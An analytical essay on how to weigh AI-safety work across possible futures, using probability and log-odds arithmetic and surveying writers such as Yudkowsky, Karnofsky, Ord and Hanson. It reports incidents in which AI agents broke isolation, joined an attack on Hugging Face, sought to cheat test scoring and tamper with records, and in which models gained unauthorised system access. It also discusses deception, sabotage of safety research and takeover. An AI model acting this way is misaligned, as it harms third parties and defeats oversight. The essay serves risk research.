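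David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has published an estimate with a much clearer baseline. In January 2026, according to Transformer, he cut his probability of human extinction caused by AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if researchers make no further progress on alignment. The new figure presumably still assumes that companies keep applying the methods they have. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, thinks the baseline matters a great deal, because the risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

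### What happened in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a formal assessment of its own models, argues that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that serious undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of the harm if such misalignment did exist. It rates the risk from misalignment as low. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that this is higher than the previous rating of "very low".

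METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. It shows that the case had gaps, not that the models were misaligned.

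The review is weak support for default success, even though an outside evaluator agreed that the risk was low, because limited capability is the reason for low risk that will stop applying soonest. If alignment training had made the models safe, the same training might be expected to work on their successors, but if they were safe because they couldn't do enough damage, the finding is almost no evidence about a future with far more capable models. Anthropic itself warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests as tests more often than it believes.

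Major evidence against default success came in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, investigate on its premises for six days. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks they could not complete honestly.

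The incident is hard to reconcile with the idea that models misbehave only when they misread what people want. The agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, and joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents using the shared message board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% quickly took part. But Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning in their chains of thought, which fits Garriga-Alonso's expectation that bad intentions will be visible. The agents showed no interest in disguising their chains of thought, even though many wanted to tamper with other records of their actions. They weren't trying to take over anything beyond what they thought would improve their scores. Most agents in the test never found the message board, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if they had.

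Anthropic has had incidents as well as OpenAI. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test was misconfigured and the connection was real. The cases are therefore milder evidence about Claude's intentions than the Hugging Face attack is about those of OpenAI's agents. How Anthropic found them matters more for planning. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but missed a fourth, from January 2026, which it discovered only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but for seven months the lack of known incidents partly reflected how thoroughly anyone had looked.

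The same events count against relying on incentives and norms. Kapoor and Narayanan think that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that already known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid a public scandal and still didn't take the precautions. The public reaction was fierce, and according to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, both OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported slowing down some of their training to improve safety. So the incentives did work, but only after the damage. That may be good enough if accidents start small and companies learn from them, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, but not if the first serious failure is permanent.

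### What "good" leaves out

If alignment turns out to be easy, AI systems will do what their developers want, and the outcome will depend on what that is. Garriga-Alonso is clear about this, and the second half of his title introduces a list of problems that would remain: factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism, markets that stop serving people, and the danger that somebody becomes "God-Emperor Forever". A planner who takes "alignment will happen by default" to mean that the future needs no help has missed these problems.

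Forethought's names for its two ways of doing good are takeover impact (lowering the risk of takeover) and trajectory impact (improving the future that follows, for instance by preventing a coup carried out with AI). If S is the chance of avoiding takeover and Q is the value of the future in that case (counting a future under AI takeover as worth nothing), the expected value of the future is S × Q. For small changes, the gain from extra work is:

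(change in S) × Q + S × (change in Q)

The first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact. The table compares them, assuming Q is 40 on a scale where the best possible future is worth 100.

| Chance of avoiding takeover (S) | Gain from removing all takeover risk | Gain from raising Q from 40 to 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 4 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.99 |

If the odds of avoiding takeover are even, raising Q by one point is worth far less than removing the risk of takeover. If the chance of avoiding takeover is already 99%, the same improvement is worth more than twice as much as removing all the remaining risk. The value of the improvement only doubles between these two cases, so most of the reversal comes from there being much less takeover risk left to remove.

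The table doesn't include how hard it is to raise Q, and there are reasons to think it is hard. People agree much more about avoiding takeover than about what a good future would be, so some work on the trajectory will help one group at another's expense. It might also make sense to wait until aligned AI systems exist and ask them how to improve the future. But that plan depends on the people who control those systems wanting to ask, and on nothing irreversible having happened by then. A small group that had already seized power would have little reason to ask.

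A planner who expects a future to go well should therefore name the risk that is solved. "This future will go well" should become "in this future, AI systems will probably follow their developers' instructions", followed by a separate judgment about each of the other risks. Forethought's list of those risks includes pandemics, war between great powers, extreme concentration of power, damage to society's ability to reason about what is true, and the permanent adoption of hastily chosen values. Forethought expects slower AI progress to help most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming, which puts catastrophes such as pandemics first and concentration of power next. Default success is also more believable for problems of this kind, because almost nobody wants a pandemic, while people who stand to gain from a concentration of power may want it very much.

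### How small is the remaining risk?

People who feel reassured about the same risk can still assign it very different probabilities. Dalrymple has sharply lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction, to 5%, but as Transformer notes, a one in 20 chance could still make AI the biggest threat humanity faces. Amodei, who also thinks pretraining gives models humanlike motivations, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

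Leverage depends on how much of the risk extra work could remove. If the chance of success is 95%, a small addition to the log-odds raises it about a fifth as much as it would at even odds. A future with a 95% chance of success therefore deserves more effort than an otherwise similar one with a 50% chance only if it is more than about five times as probable. For a future with a 99% chance, the threshold is about 25 times. An honest judgment that things will probably go well can justify a moderate cut in effort, but not neglect. As the previous section showed, a planner who believes the chance is 99% when it is really 90% undervalues the work by a factor of nine.

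It would be hard to defend a 99% probability that things will go well without extra help now. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. Companies report results on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those particular tests. Someone who accepts this might still think success is likely, but they would have to admit that an estimate of, say, 95% is an average over quite different possibilities.

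The remedy is to split the future into its safe and unsafe parts. For example, nine-tenths of a future with a 95% chance of success might consist of worlds where ordinary training produces aligned systems and the chance of success is 99.9%. In the other tenth, models look just as well behaved until they exceed human ability, but then the training methods fail and the chance of success is 50%. The overall chance is about 95%. But if extra work adds the same small amount to the log-odds of success in both parts, about 97% of its value comes from the unsafe tenth.

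Splitting the future also changes which work looks useful. More testing of ordinary training on current models would mostly improve the safe part, which needs no help. In the unsafe part, people need ways to supervise systems more capable than they are, which Hubinger, Leike and Greenblatt all regard as the problem nobody has yet had to face. If the planner gave the original future a credence of 60%, the unsafe part gets 6%, and the planner should consider funding it as they would any other future with that probability and even odds of success. Other futures may still be better uses of the money, but the planner will have compared the unsafe part with them instead of discarding it along with the safe part.

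Splitting the future into a safe part and an unsafe part can also lower the estimated value of the work. In this example, the average of the two slopes is about half the slope calculated at 95%, because effort barely helps in the safe part and only a tenth of the future is unsafe. A planner who can't aim the work at the unsafe part should therefore expect less from it than the slope at 95% suggests.

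### Signs that would reopen the question

A planner who has decided that a future will go well has little reason to keep studying it, and may be the last to notice if the decision was wrong. To guard against this, the planner should choose in advance, for each of the four grounds, some observations that would reopen the question. Garriga-Alonso did something like this in his exchange with Hubinger, where he listed assumptions whose failure would be bad news for his view. He assumed that people can check each new model with less and less effort, that each model's values stay close to those of the one before, and that well-behaved models don't produce false safety research without leaving traces that people could find.

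| Ground | A sign that would reopen the question |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training produces aligned systems | A new model takes more human effort to check than the last one did, or falsifies safety research without a trace in its reasoning |
| Commercial incentives punish unsafe products | A company that skips known precautions gains customers from one that takes them |
| Existing law and norms are sufficient | An AI agent causes serious damage and no court or regulator can hold anyone responsible |
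| AI progress stalls | AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors |

The last sign may already have appeared. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much fuller access than its October review, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This is hard to settle partly because Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability had become too easy for its models, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes. A test that every new model passes can't show that one of them is more capable than the others. A planner who relies on such a sign needs a harder test in reserve, or should reopen the question when the existing test stops distinguishing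 between models.

Some signs that a future is less safe than expected would also come too late, such as an attempted takeover that might succeed. The Hugging Face attack was a more useful sign because it was serious enough to be informative but small enough to recover from. Someone who had put the chance of success at 99% might reasonably have lowered it to 95% afterwards, which would make the same piece of work nearly five times as valuable.

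## Hopelessness: the claim that nothing can help

A planner can also neglect a future because it seems hopeless. In one version of the foundation's example, the most probable future was a reckless race with a 1% chance of a good outcome, and another team would raise that only to 1.02%. Giving up on such a future makes sense if success is very unlikely, extra effort would barely change that, no other kind of action would do better, and nothing short of full success is worth having. A good argument that success is unlikely doesn't establish the other three conditions.

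### Yudkowsky's case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made the best-known case that humanity will probably fail. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) explains the mathematics behind this case through his invented dialogue. Amber has invested in a company that raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security only once the prototype works. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to give him some tips, and argues that raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

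Coral replies that nobody can simply add ten percentage points to a project like that. If the odds against it are 1,000,000 to 1, tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which raises the chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. Coral thinks it is far more useful to help a project that starts at 15%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise that project's chance to about 47%, which is a gain roughly 80,000 times as large.

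In April 2022 Yudkowsky applied the curve to humanity. He wrote that nobody had a plan for alignment that could work, and that better warnings wouldn't make up for this. Suppose researchers who study the inner workings of AI models find signs that a new model is planning to deceive its developers. The managers ask what to do, learn that nobody knows how to build a model that won't deceive them, and carry on because their rivals are close behind. Even if Google DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later.

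Yudkowsky published this on April Fools' Day and ended with a joke about whether he meant it. But Jeffrey Ladish had heard him say much the same at other times and took most of it seriously in his reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022).

### Counting progress in log-odds

It is hard to stay motivated when doubling humanity's chance of survival still leaves it near 0%. Yudkowsky therefore proposed helping humanity "die with dignity" instead, with dignity measured as the log-odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity, whatever the odds were before. This isn't advice to give up, because anything that increases dignity also makes survival more likely. One of Ladish's readers explained that the goal is practical because people can still tell which of two plans is more sensible when both seem to leave the chance of survival at 0%.

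The table shows how much probability one bit is worth.

| Chance of success before | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A bit is worth about 17 times as much at 50% as at 1%. (For very small gains the ratio is 25, as the slope p(1−p) implies.)

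Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims but liked the unit because it helps optimists and pessimists talk to each other. He imagined a major breakthrough in alignment. Someone who had put the risk of doom at 20% might lower it to 10%, while Yudkowsky might go from 99% to 98%. The first estimate fell by ten percentage points and the second by only one, but both people think the odds of survival have roughly doubled, from 4:1 to 9:1 for the optimist and from 1:99 to 2:98 for Yudkowsky. So they can agree about how much the breakthrough helped even though they disagree about how far there was to go.

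Christiano also described a case in which the agreement would be exact. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of research exceeds some threshold T, and that the quality people will achieve is uncertain, following a logistic distribution with mean m and spread s. The chance of success is then:

p = 1/(1 + e^−((m−T)/s))

The log-odds of success are (m−T)/s, so work that raises m by one unit adds 1/s to them. A pessimist thinks T is higher than an optimist does, but they will agree on this gain if they agree about s and the distribution is roughly logistic. Another reader compared the situation to opening a combination lock in the dark, where learning that the first digit is 3 provides 3.3 bits of information whether the lock has three dials or ten.

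However, log-odds are a poor unit for choosing between futures. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with a 1% chance of success and the other with a 50% chance. One project would add one bit to the log-odds of success in the first future, and another would add a fifth of a bit in the second. The first project looks five times as good in bits, but it raises the overall chance of success by only 0.5 percentage points, while the second raises it by 1.7. A planner can use log-odds to compare projects within one future, but has to convert the gains into probability to compare projects across futures.

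Yudkowsky has treated his own time in much the same way. He wrote that he worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was near 50%, and burned himself out to some degree. By 2022 he thought extra effort would change that chance much less, and he was taking some time off.

### Hopeful futures or the likely one

If the most likely future is nearly hopeless, a planner could work on less likely futures where the chances are better. Ladish calls this "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A losing player works out which cards, called outs, could still win the game, and plays as if one of them will turn up.

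Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, with a more motivating name, and warned readers against relying entirely on one clever scheme. People who see nothing that could help should look for things that might, such as talented researchers or policies that would allow more time. If any successful plan needs several things to go right, working on one of them is also reasonable while the others still look doubtful.

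Several readers objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who thinks that only one desperate policy can save the world may pursue it recklessly and ruin chances they never noticed. One possible out is that the next few turns go less badly than expected, in which case ordinary careful play does better than gambling on a particular card.

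By then some people were using "playing to your outs" to mean what Ladish had warned against, acting as if alignment is easy because everyone is doomed if it isn't. The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake argued for working on the case where alignment is hard. Leake compared the expected value of work in the two cases and chose the hard one because it seemed probable enough and Leake had a plan for it that seemed workable enough. That choice depended on Leake not thinking the hard case was hopeless. Someone who agreed about the probabilities but had no such plan could reasonably choose the easy case.

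Rob Bensinger of MIRI was more concerned about how the whole field divided its effort. In 2022 he thought nearly everyone working full-time on alignment was making optimistic assumptions, so their research couldn't help in the world MIRI considered most likely. He wanted some effort to go to research of that kind, but more to long shots that would help in MIRI's most likely world if they succeeded. If he was right about what everyone else was doing, those long shots were also less crowded.

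### The cost of convenient assumptions

Yudkowsky's main objection to planning for hopeful futures is that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. They meet an unpleasant claim, say that everyone is doomed if it is true, and carry on as if it were false, then do the same with the next one. If a plan needs five such assumptions, each independent and 30% likely to be true, the planner is working on a future with a 0.24% chance (0.3⁵) without ever having knowingly accepted odds worse than 30%.

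Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, saw something similar when he asked three junior alignment researchers to play the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. They had to write a complete plan for a level before making any moves. Each decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and gave that assumption about a 70% chance. When the plan failed, they chose another assumption and were about as confident in that one. All nine of their predictions were wrong, which would happen about once in 40,000 times if their estimates had been sound and independent.

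The test was tiny, and a later group with more experienced people did better. The players also knew the level had a solution, so they could reasonably infer that they had misunderstood something, but they were too confident about what it was. A planner working on AI has no guarantee that a solution exists.

To see how many convenient assumptions a planner can reasonably make, suppose the chance of success is 50% if they all hold and 1% otherwise. Suppose also that a project would add the same small amount to the log-odds of success in whichever case it was designed for.

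| Assumptions, each with a 30% chance | Chance that all hold | Value of aiming at the hopeful case, compared with aiming at the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 11 times |
| 2 | 9% | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.7 times |
| 5 | 0.24% | 0.06 times |

With these numbers, the hopeful case is the better target if it needs two convenient assumptions, but not if it needs three. Yudkowsky allowed only one, ever. But the limit depends on how bad the likely future is. If the chance of success there is one in a million, aiming at the hopeful case is still about 600 times as valuable as aiming at the likely one, even with five assumptions. By this arithmetic, the more hopeless someone thinks the likely future is, the more convenient assumptions they can make, so it can't justify Yudkowsky's limit of one for people as pessimistic as he is.

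He also gives this advice because he thinks the assumptions people choose are usually far less likely than 30%, and that desperate schemes tend to do harm. He expects that anything that does make the problem easier will be something nobody predicted, and that the people who kept working on the real problem will be best placed to use it. This last reason is a good one for work that would help under many different surprises, but weaker for work that helps only if the likely future turns out exactly as bad as expected.

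The 0.24% figure needs caution too, because multiplying many probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who had estimated the danger in stages, reviews Yudkowsky's own warnings about this. People forget to raise the later probabilities when the earlier stages come true, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they give middling probabilities to everything, so a long enough list drives any product towards zero. If the first convenient assumption has a 30% chance, and each of the other four has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 12%, about fifty times the original figure. A planner should write down the assumptions, estimate each one given those before it, and check the product against a direct estimate of the whole.

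### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, replied in 2023 that humanity's chances aren't so low that extra work barely improves them. He gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. If the chance of success follows a logistic curve, the same extra work raises it about nine times as much at 10% as at 1%, so two people who both expect disaster can disagree a lot about whether the work is worthwhile.

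Karnofsky's sketch of success began with AI systems roughly as capable as people. These might be easy to align, because training on human text could teach them what a supervisor wants, and they might not yet be able to fool the supervisor reliably. Developers could add fairly simple checks, such as training some systems to argue that others are dangerous and having people investigate a random sample of the arguments. If aligned systems came to outnumber misaligned ones, they could help with safety research, persuade governments to act by demonstrating the danger, or fix the security holes that a rogue system would exploit.

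Karnofsky considered three objections: AI might quickly pass human level before the aligned systems could help, systems might need ambitious goals to become that capable, or a few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumbered them. He found each plausible but less than 50% likely. If each had a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be a 12.5% chance that all three were wrong. Karnofsky can therefore take the objections very seriously and still keep his figure of more than 10%, although other things could also go wrong.

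Some of what he feared has since happened. In early 2023 the best models had received little reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards results, and he guessed correctly that companies would come to rely on it more. The Hugging Face attack was the kind of behaviour he thought such training might encourage. But the agents did not disguise their reasoning, and his argument depends on this sort of luck.

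Karnofsky also thought that successful human projects usually look like a mess from close up, and gave the eradication of smallpox as an example. A bed net with large holes in it may still prevent malaria. Lukas Gloor, a researcher who commented on the argument, was less comforted by history, because the people who introduce a powerful technology have rarely shown much foresight about its effects. Both points are about what to expect before looking at AI in particular, and neither supports anything close to certainty. (A planner who can't tell whether a future is doomed or safe has a different problem from one who is sure it is doomed.)

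### No known method and no possible method

People who call alignment hopeless may mean that nobody knows how to do it, or that nobody could find out in time. The second claim is much harder to support. *How hard a problem is alignment? My opinionated answer* (2026) grades difficulty on a scale that distinguishes problems like P versus NP, an open question in computer science, from impossible ones.

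Yudkowsky has argued that powerful AI could arrive sooner than experts expect. He recalled that Enrico Fermi thought nuclear chain reactions might be 50 years away, two years before building the first reactor, and that the Wright brothers made a similar misjudgment about flight. One of Leake's readers observed that a solution to alignment could also arrive sooner than experts expect. Stories like Fermi's are weak evidence, since people seldom retell the ones in which the experts were right to be pessimistic. Another reader argued that someone who devotes their life to building a time machine because the benefits would be immense ought to stop at some point.

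Yudkowsky's better argument is that alignment is a new kind of problem in which people can't fully test a solution before relying on it. He compares it to building rockets and securing computers, where plans that look sound on paper usually fail. If a plan for such a problem seems to have a 40% chance of working, he thinks its real chance is about zero.

That may be a fair adjustment for any one plan, but it doesn't follow that every plan will fail. If researchers tried 100 approaches, each with an independent 1% chance of working, at least one would work 63% of the time. But if all 100 relied on the same false assumption, they would all fail. The variety of the research therefore matters as much as the amount, which is why Bensinger wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of different angles.

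AI systems may also find methods that people can't. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* also expresses Garriga-Alonso's hope that each model will help align the next, and suggests that AI systems might invent tools for reading a successor's mind. This might be easier for them than for people, because the two systems could "think" in the same language. For this to work, the first generation would have to be trustworthy, and Hubinger's worry about sabotage would apply at every step. Still, a planner should replace "there is no method" with an estimate of the chance that a person or an AI system will find one before it is needed.

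### When research fails but delay might work

Someone who thinks technical research is hopeless may still think other kinds of action could help. Even in the drone dialogue, Coral has a suggestion for Amber, which is to back a rival company led by someone with a talent for security. She warns that the company would need far more money than Mr. Topaz has, because secure systems take longer to build.

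MIRI went through a similar change. By 2022 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, among the field's best-known pessimists about alignment research, thought MIRI's research was progressing too slowly to matter before powerful AI arrived. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss the danger, MIRI adopted a new strategy that included trying to influence policy.

Yudkowsky's argument that Facebook would build the dangerous system a year later is a good one against relying on restraint by two companies, but a much weaker one against a rule that binds every company. Readers of his 2022 essay disagreed about whether governments could enforce such a rule. One gave a serious policy effort more than a 50% chance of success. Others pointed out that a US moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous did little to stop one prominent researcher, because officials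 decided it didn't cover his work. A supporter of regulation answered that if building advanced AI cost over $1 billion, regulators might have fewer than 20 Western companies to watch, and each would have a reason to report rivals that cheated.

A planner can put delay into the same calculation as research. Suppose the chance of success is 1% if AI research is automated in two years and 20% if governments postpone automation by a decade (invented figures). A campaign that makes the delay one percentage point more likely adds 0.19 points to the chance of success, nearly ten times as much as the foundation's research team. The campaign may fail, but for different reasons than alignment research would, so the planner needs to estimate each one's chances separately.

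### A large effort on a flat curve

A large joint effort could move humanity to a steeper part of the curve. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 50% takes 4.6 units of log-odds, or 6.6 bits. If each research team adds 0.02 units, as in the foundation's example, that takes about 230 teams. The first team raises the chance by 0.02 percentage points and the last by about 0.5. The average is about 0.2, roughly ten times the first team's contribution.

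A foundation that can pay for only one team is right to be discouraged by the first figure, unless its grant would bring in others. A government or a large group of funders should look at the average. Funders could each promise money on the condition that enough others join.

But teams may not keep adding the same amount. If the odds rise in proportion to total effort (β = 1 in the response curve), improving them 99-fold takes 99 times as much effort. If they rise with the square of effort, it takes about ten times as much. And in a race that ends within months, recruiting and training that many people may be impossible, however much money is available.

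Yudkowsky agreed that many small contributions could in principle add up to survival. But he expected only a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, followed by bad news that would outweigh them. If the 1% estimate already allows for unpleasant surprises, discounting the value of the projects because of them would count the bad news twice.

### Degrees of failure

The case for hopelessness also depends on failure being all or nothing. *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* says "we get no points for almost." That is plausible for some near misses. A treaty that countries almost sign restrains nobody, and if a misaligned AI system kills everyone, it makes no difference that its developers almost noticed the fault.

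Some failures are much worse than others. Suppose a good future is worth 100 units, a future in which AI systems take over but people survive is worth 10, and extinction is worth nothing. If the chance of success is 1%, doubling the odds of success gains about one unit, ignoring the value of outcomes after a takeover. Raising the chance that people survive a takeover from 30% to 50% gains about two. Both figures depend on invented values, but in this example a planner who counted only full success would overlook the better project.

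Delay also has value. Even if restraint by two companies only postponed extinction by a year, as Yudkowsky suggested it might, some eight billion people would live another year, and researchers would have another year to look for a solution.

Partial success can be worse than failure, though. Bensinger warned that rushing to make AI pursue the full range of human values, and getting it only 95% right, would carry a far larger risk of extreme suffering than rushing to build a system for a few limited tasks. A planner should therefore value each kind of outcome separately, including any worse than extinction, and check whether a project that makes success slightly more likely also makes those worse outcomes more likely.

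## Crowding: the claim that others are already doing the work

A planner who thinks a future is neither safe nor hopeless may still give it little weight because others are already doing the work. In the crowded version of the foundation's example, so many people were already working on safety that another research team added only 0.02 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome.

Crowding and default success both suggest that the planner isn't needed, but a crowded problem can still end badly. In the example, the chance of failure is 50% even with all those people working to reduce it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that real models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the rising stakes. A planner who knows that thousands of people work on alignment can estimate what the next person would add, but has little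 idea whether they will succeed.

### Three mechanisms

Extra effort adds little if the best opportunities are gone (diminishing returns), if someone else would have done the same task (replacement), or if people who join later will make today's work redundant (expected later effort). Donny Feng's essay on how charities choose causes separates diminishing returns from duplication. The two problems need different remedies. Someone worried about replacement can pick a task that nobody else would do, but this helps little against diminishing returns, because the tasks nobody has taken are usually less valuable.

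*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns don't always make a crowded field a bad choice. Suppose n people working in one field produce a total benefit of 500 × ln(n), and n people working in another produce 10 × ln(n). If the first field has 1,000 people and the second has 100, one more person adds about 0.5 units of benefit in the first and 0.1 in the second, so the first is five times as good a choice despite having ten times as many people. Feng points out that returns can also increase, for example when a safety standard becomes more useful as more companies adopt it.

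80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains replaceability with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon saves fewer than 100 lives if another surgeon would have taken the job. 80,000 Hours had promoted this argument in its early years, but apologised in the article because it feared it had discouraged some people too much from taking valuable jobs. It now argued that replaceability matters less than it had suggested, because the employer might not find anyone else, the best candidate may be much better than the next one, and whoever would have taken the job can do something useful elsewhere.

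A planner can combine these effects in one calculation. Suppose a researcher would do 10 units of good in a job. If they turn it down, there is a 70% chance that the employer will hire someone who would do 8 units in the job. That person could do 3 units elsewhere if not hired. Taking the job therefore adds the researcher's 10 units, minus an expected 5.6 that the replacement would have done there, plus an expected 2.1 that the replacement could do elsewhere. The net gain is 6.5 units, about two-thirds of the apparent impact, even though the researcher is fairly replaceable.

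Organisations can also replace each other's spending. A company that wants to stop its models from deleting customers' files will fund that work as long as it earns more than spending the same money on new abilities would. If a charity does some of the work for free, the company can spend what it saves on making its models more capable.

Replacement often means that others would reach the same result, but later. In the foundation's example, others would have made most of the new team's discoveries within a few weeks of the team. Suppose the delay is three weeks, and dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in any week of the next two years. The chance that it arrives while only the new team has the discovery is about 3%, so the discovery is worth about 3% of what it would be worth if nobody else were going to make it. If dangerous AI is instead certain to arrive within ten weeks, with each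 week equally likely, the figure is 30%. Replacement is therefore a weaker reason to stay out of the work when dangerous AI is likely to arrive very soon.

### The case for waiting

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord thought that specific research on a distant risk might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Early researchers may choose the wrong risk or method. Mainstream researchers might have done the work anyway, or later tools might have made it easier.

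Ord thought other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, the people in it should find out soon. Training and better organisation help for longer if they come first, and an hour spent on recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to start early because people must finish its many stages in order.

This reasoning assumed plenty of time. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If AI automates AI research during 2027, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast, other people may have almost no time left to do the work.

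The economist Robin Hanson made a broader case for waiting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He expects AI to develop like earlier technologies, with many competing suppliers, gradual progress, and people solving most problems as they appear. He argues that money invested now will pay for more analysis later, when people can see how AI systems do the tasks where losing control would matter. He thinks early work on control would make more sense if one system might suddenly overtake all the others, but he considers that unlikely. He said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that spending now instead of later needs a compelling reason, and that he hadn't heard one.

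Hanson's argument for waiting works best for failures that people can survive and learn from. In 2022 he wrote that no machine learning system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 wasn't a coup, but it provided some of the detail about loss of control that he wanted to wait for, so even someone who accepted his argument then has less reason to wait now.

### Cotton-Barratt and Ord on takeoff speed

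Expected later effort is also why Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised safety researchers in 2014 to concentrate on fast takeoffs, lasting months, weeks or days. People would do less safety work in total in these than in slow takeoffs, lasting years or decades. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff was more likely to end well. Researchers would have time to see what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would spread through society, perhaps until safety work had as much support as work on climate change, or more, and people might then do hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Competitors would also have time to catch up, so the world would depend less on the behaviour of a single AI system, though Cotton-Barratt and Ord weren't sure that having many competing systems would be better overall.

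They gave different advice to people choosing a strategy, who should generally try to make a slow takeoff more likely and would be mistaken to assume a fast one.

The response curve can show how strong the case is for aiming research at fast takeoffs. Suppose a planner gives a fast takeoff a 10% probability and a 5% chance of success, and a slow takeoff a 90% probability, a 50% chance of success and 200 times as much work. If β is the same in both, the gain from extra work is proportional to 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.95 for the fast takeoff and 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200 for the slow one. Research aimed at the fast takeoff is then about four times as valuable, even though the planner thinks it is a ninth as likely to happen and much less likely to end well. The two are equal if a slow takeoff attracts about 47 times as much work, so the conclusion depends on a very large difference in effort, and "hundreds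 of times" was a guess about a field that was tiny in 2014.

The warning about strategy would still apply if the difference were smaller. With the same figures, moving one percentage point of probability from the fast takeoff to the slow one raises the overall chance of success by 0.45 points. A planner who treated a fast takeoff as certain would see no value in trying to make a slow one more likely.

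Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrated this with neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would probably be harder to understand and control, so it would be a bad kind of AI to have in a fast takeoff. But because it is hard to understand, it might also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They thought people should perhaps prefer it for that reason. They also worried that warning people about AI that rapidly improves itself could encourage some of them to build it.

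### Which tasks will others leave undone?

In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), Shlegeris accepted that a slow takeoff would bring many more people into alignment research, but argued that people already worried about takeover should work out which parts of the problem companies will neglect, and help there. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so those people do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems show many of the same problems first, and companies work on them for ordinary reasons.

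Shlegeris changed his mind about several well-known alignment methods, including debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. He had thought somebody needed to champion these methods. He came to think that developers would use simple versions of them anyway, because anyone with a model that answers questions will use it to help check the next model. He was less sure that developers would push the methods to their limits.

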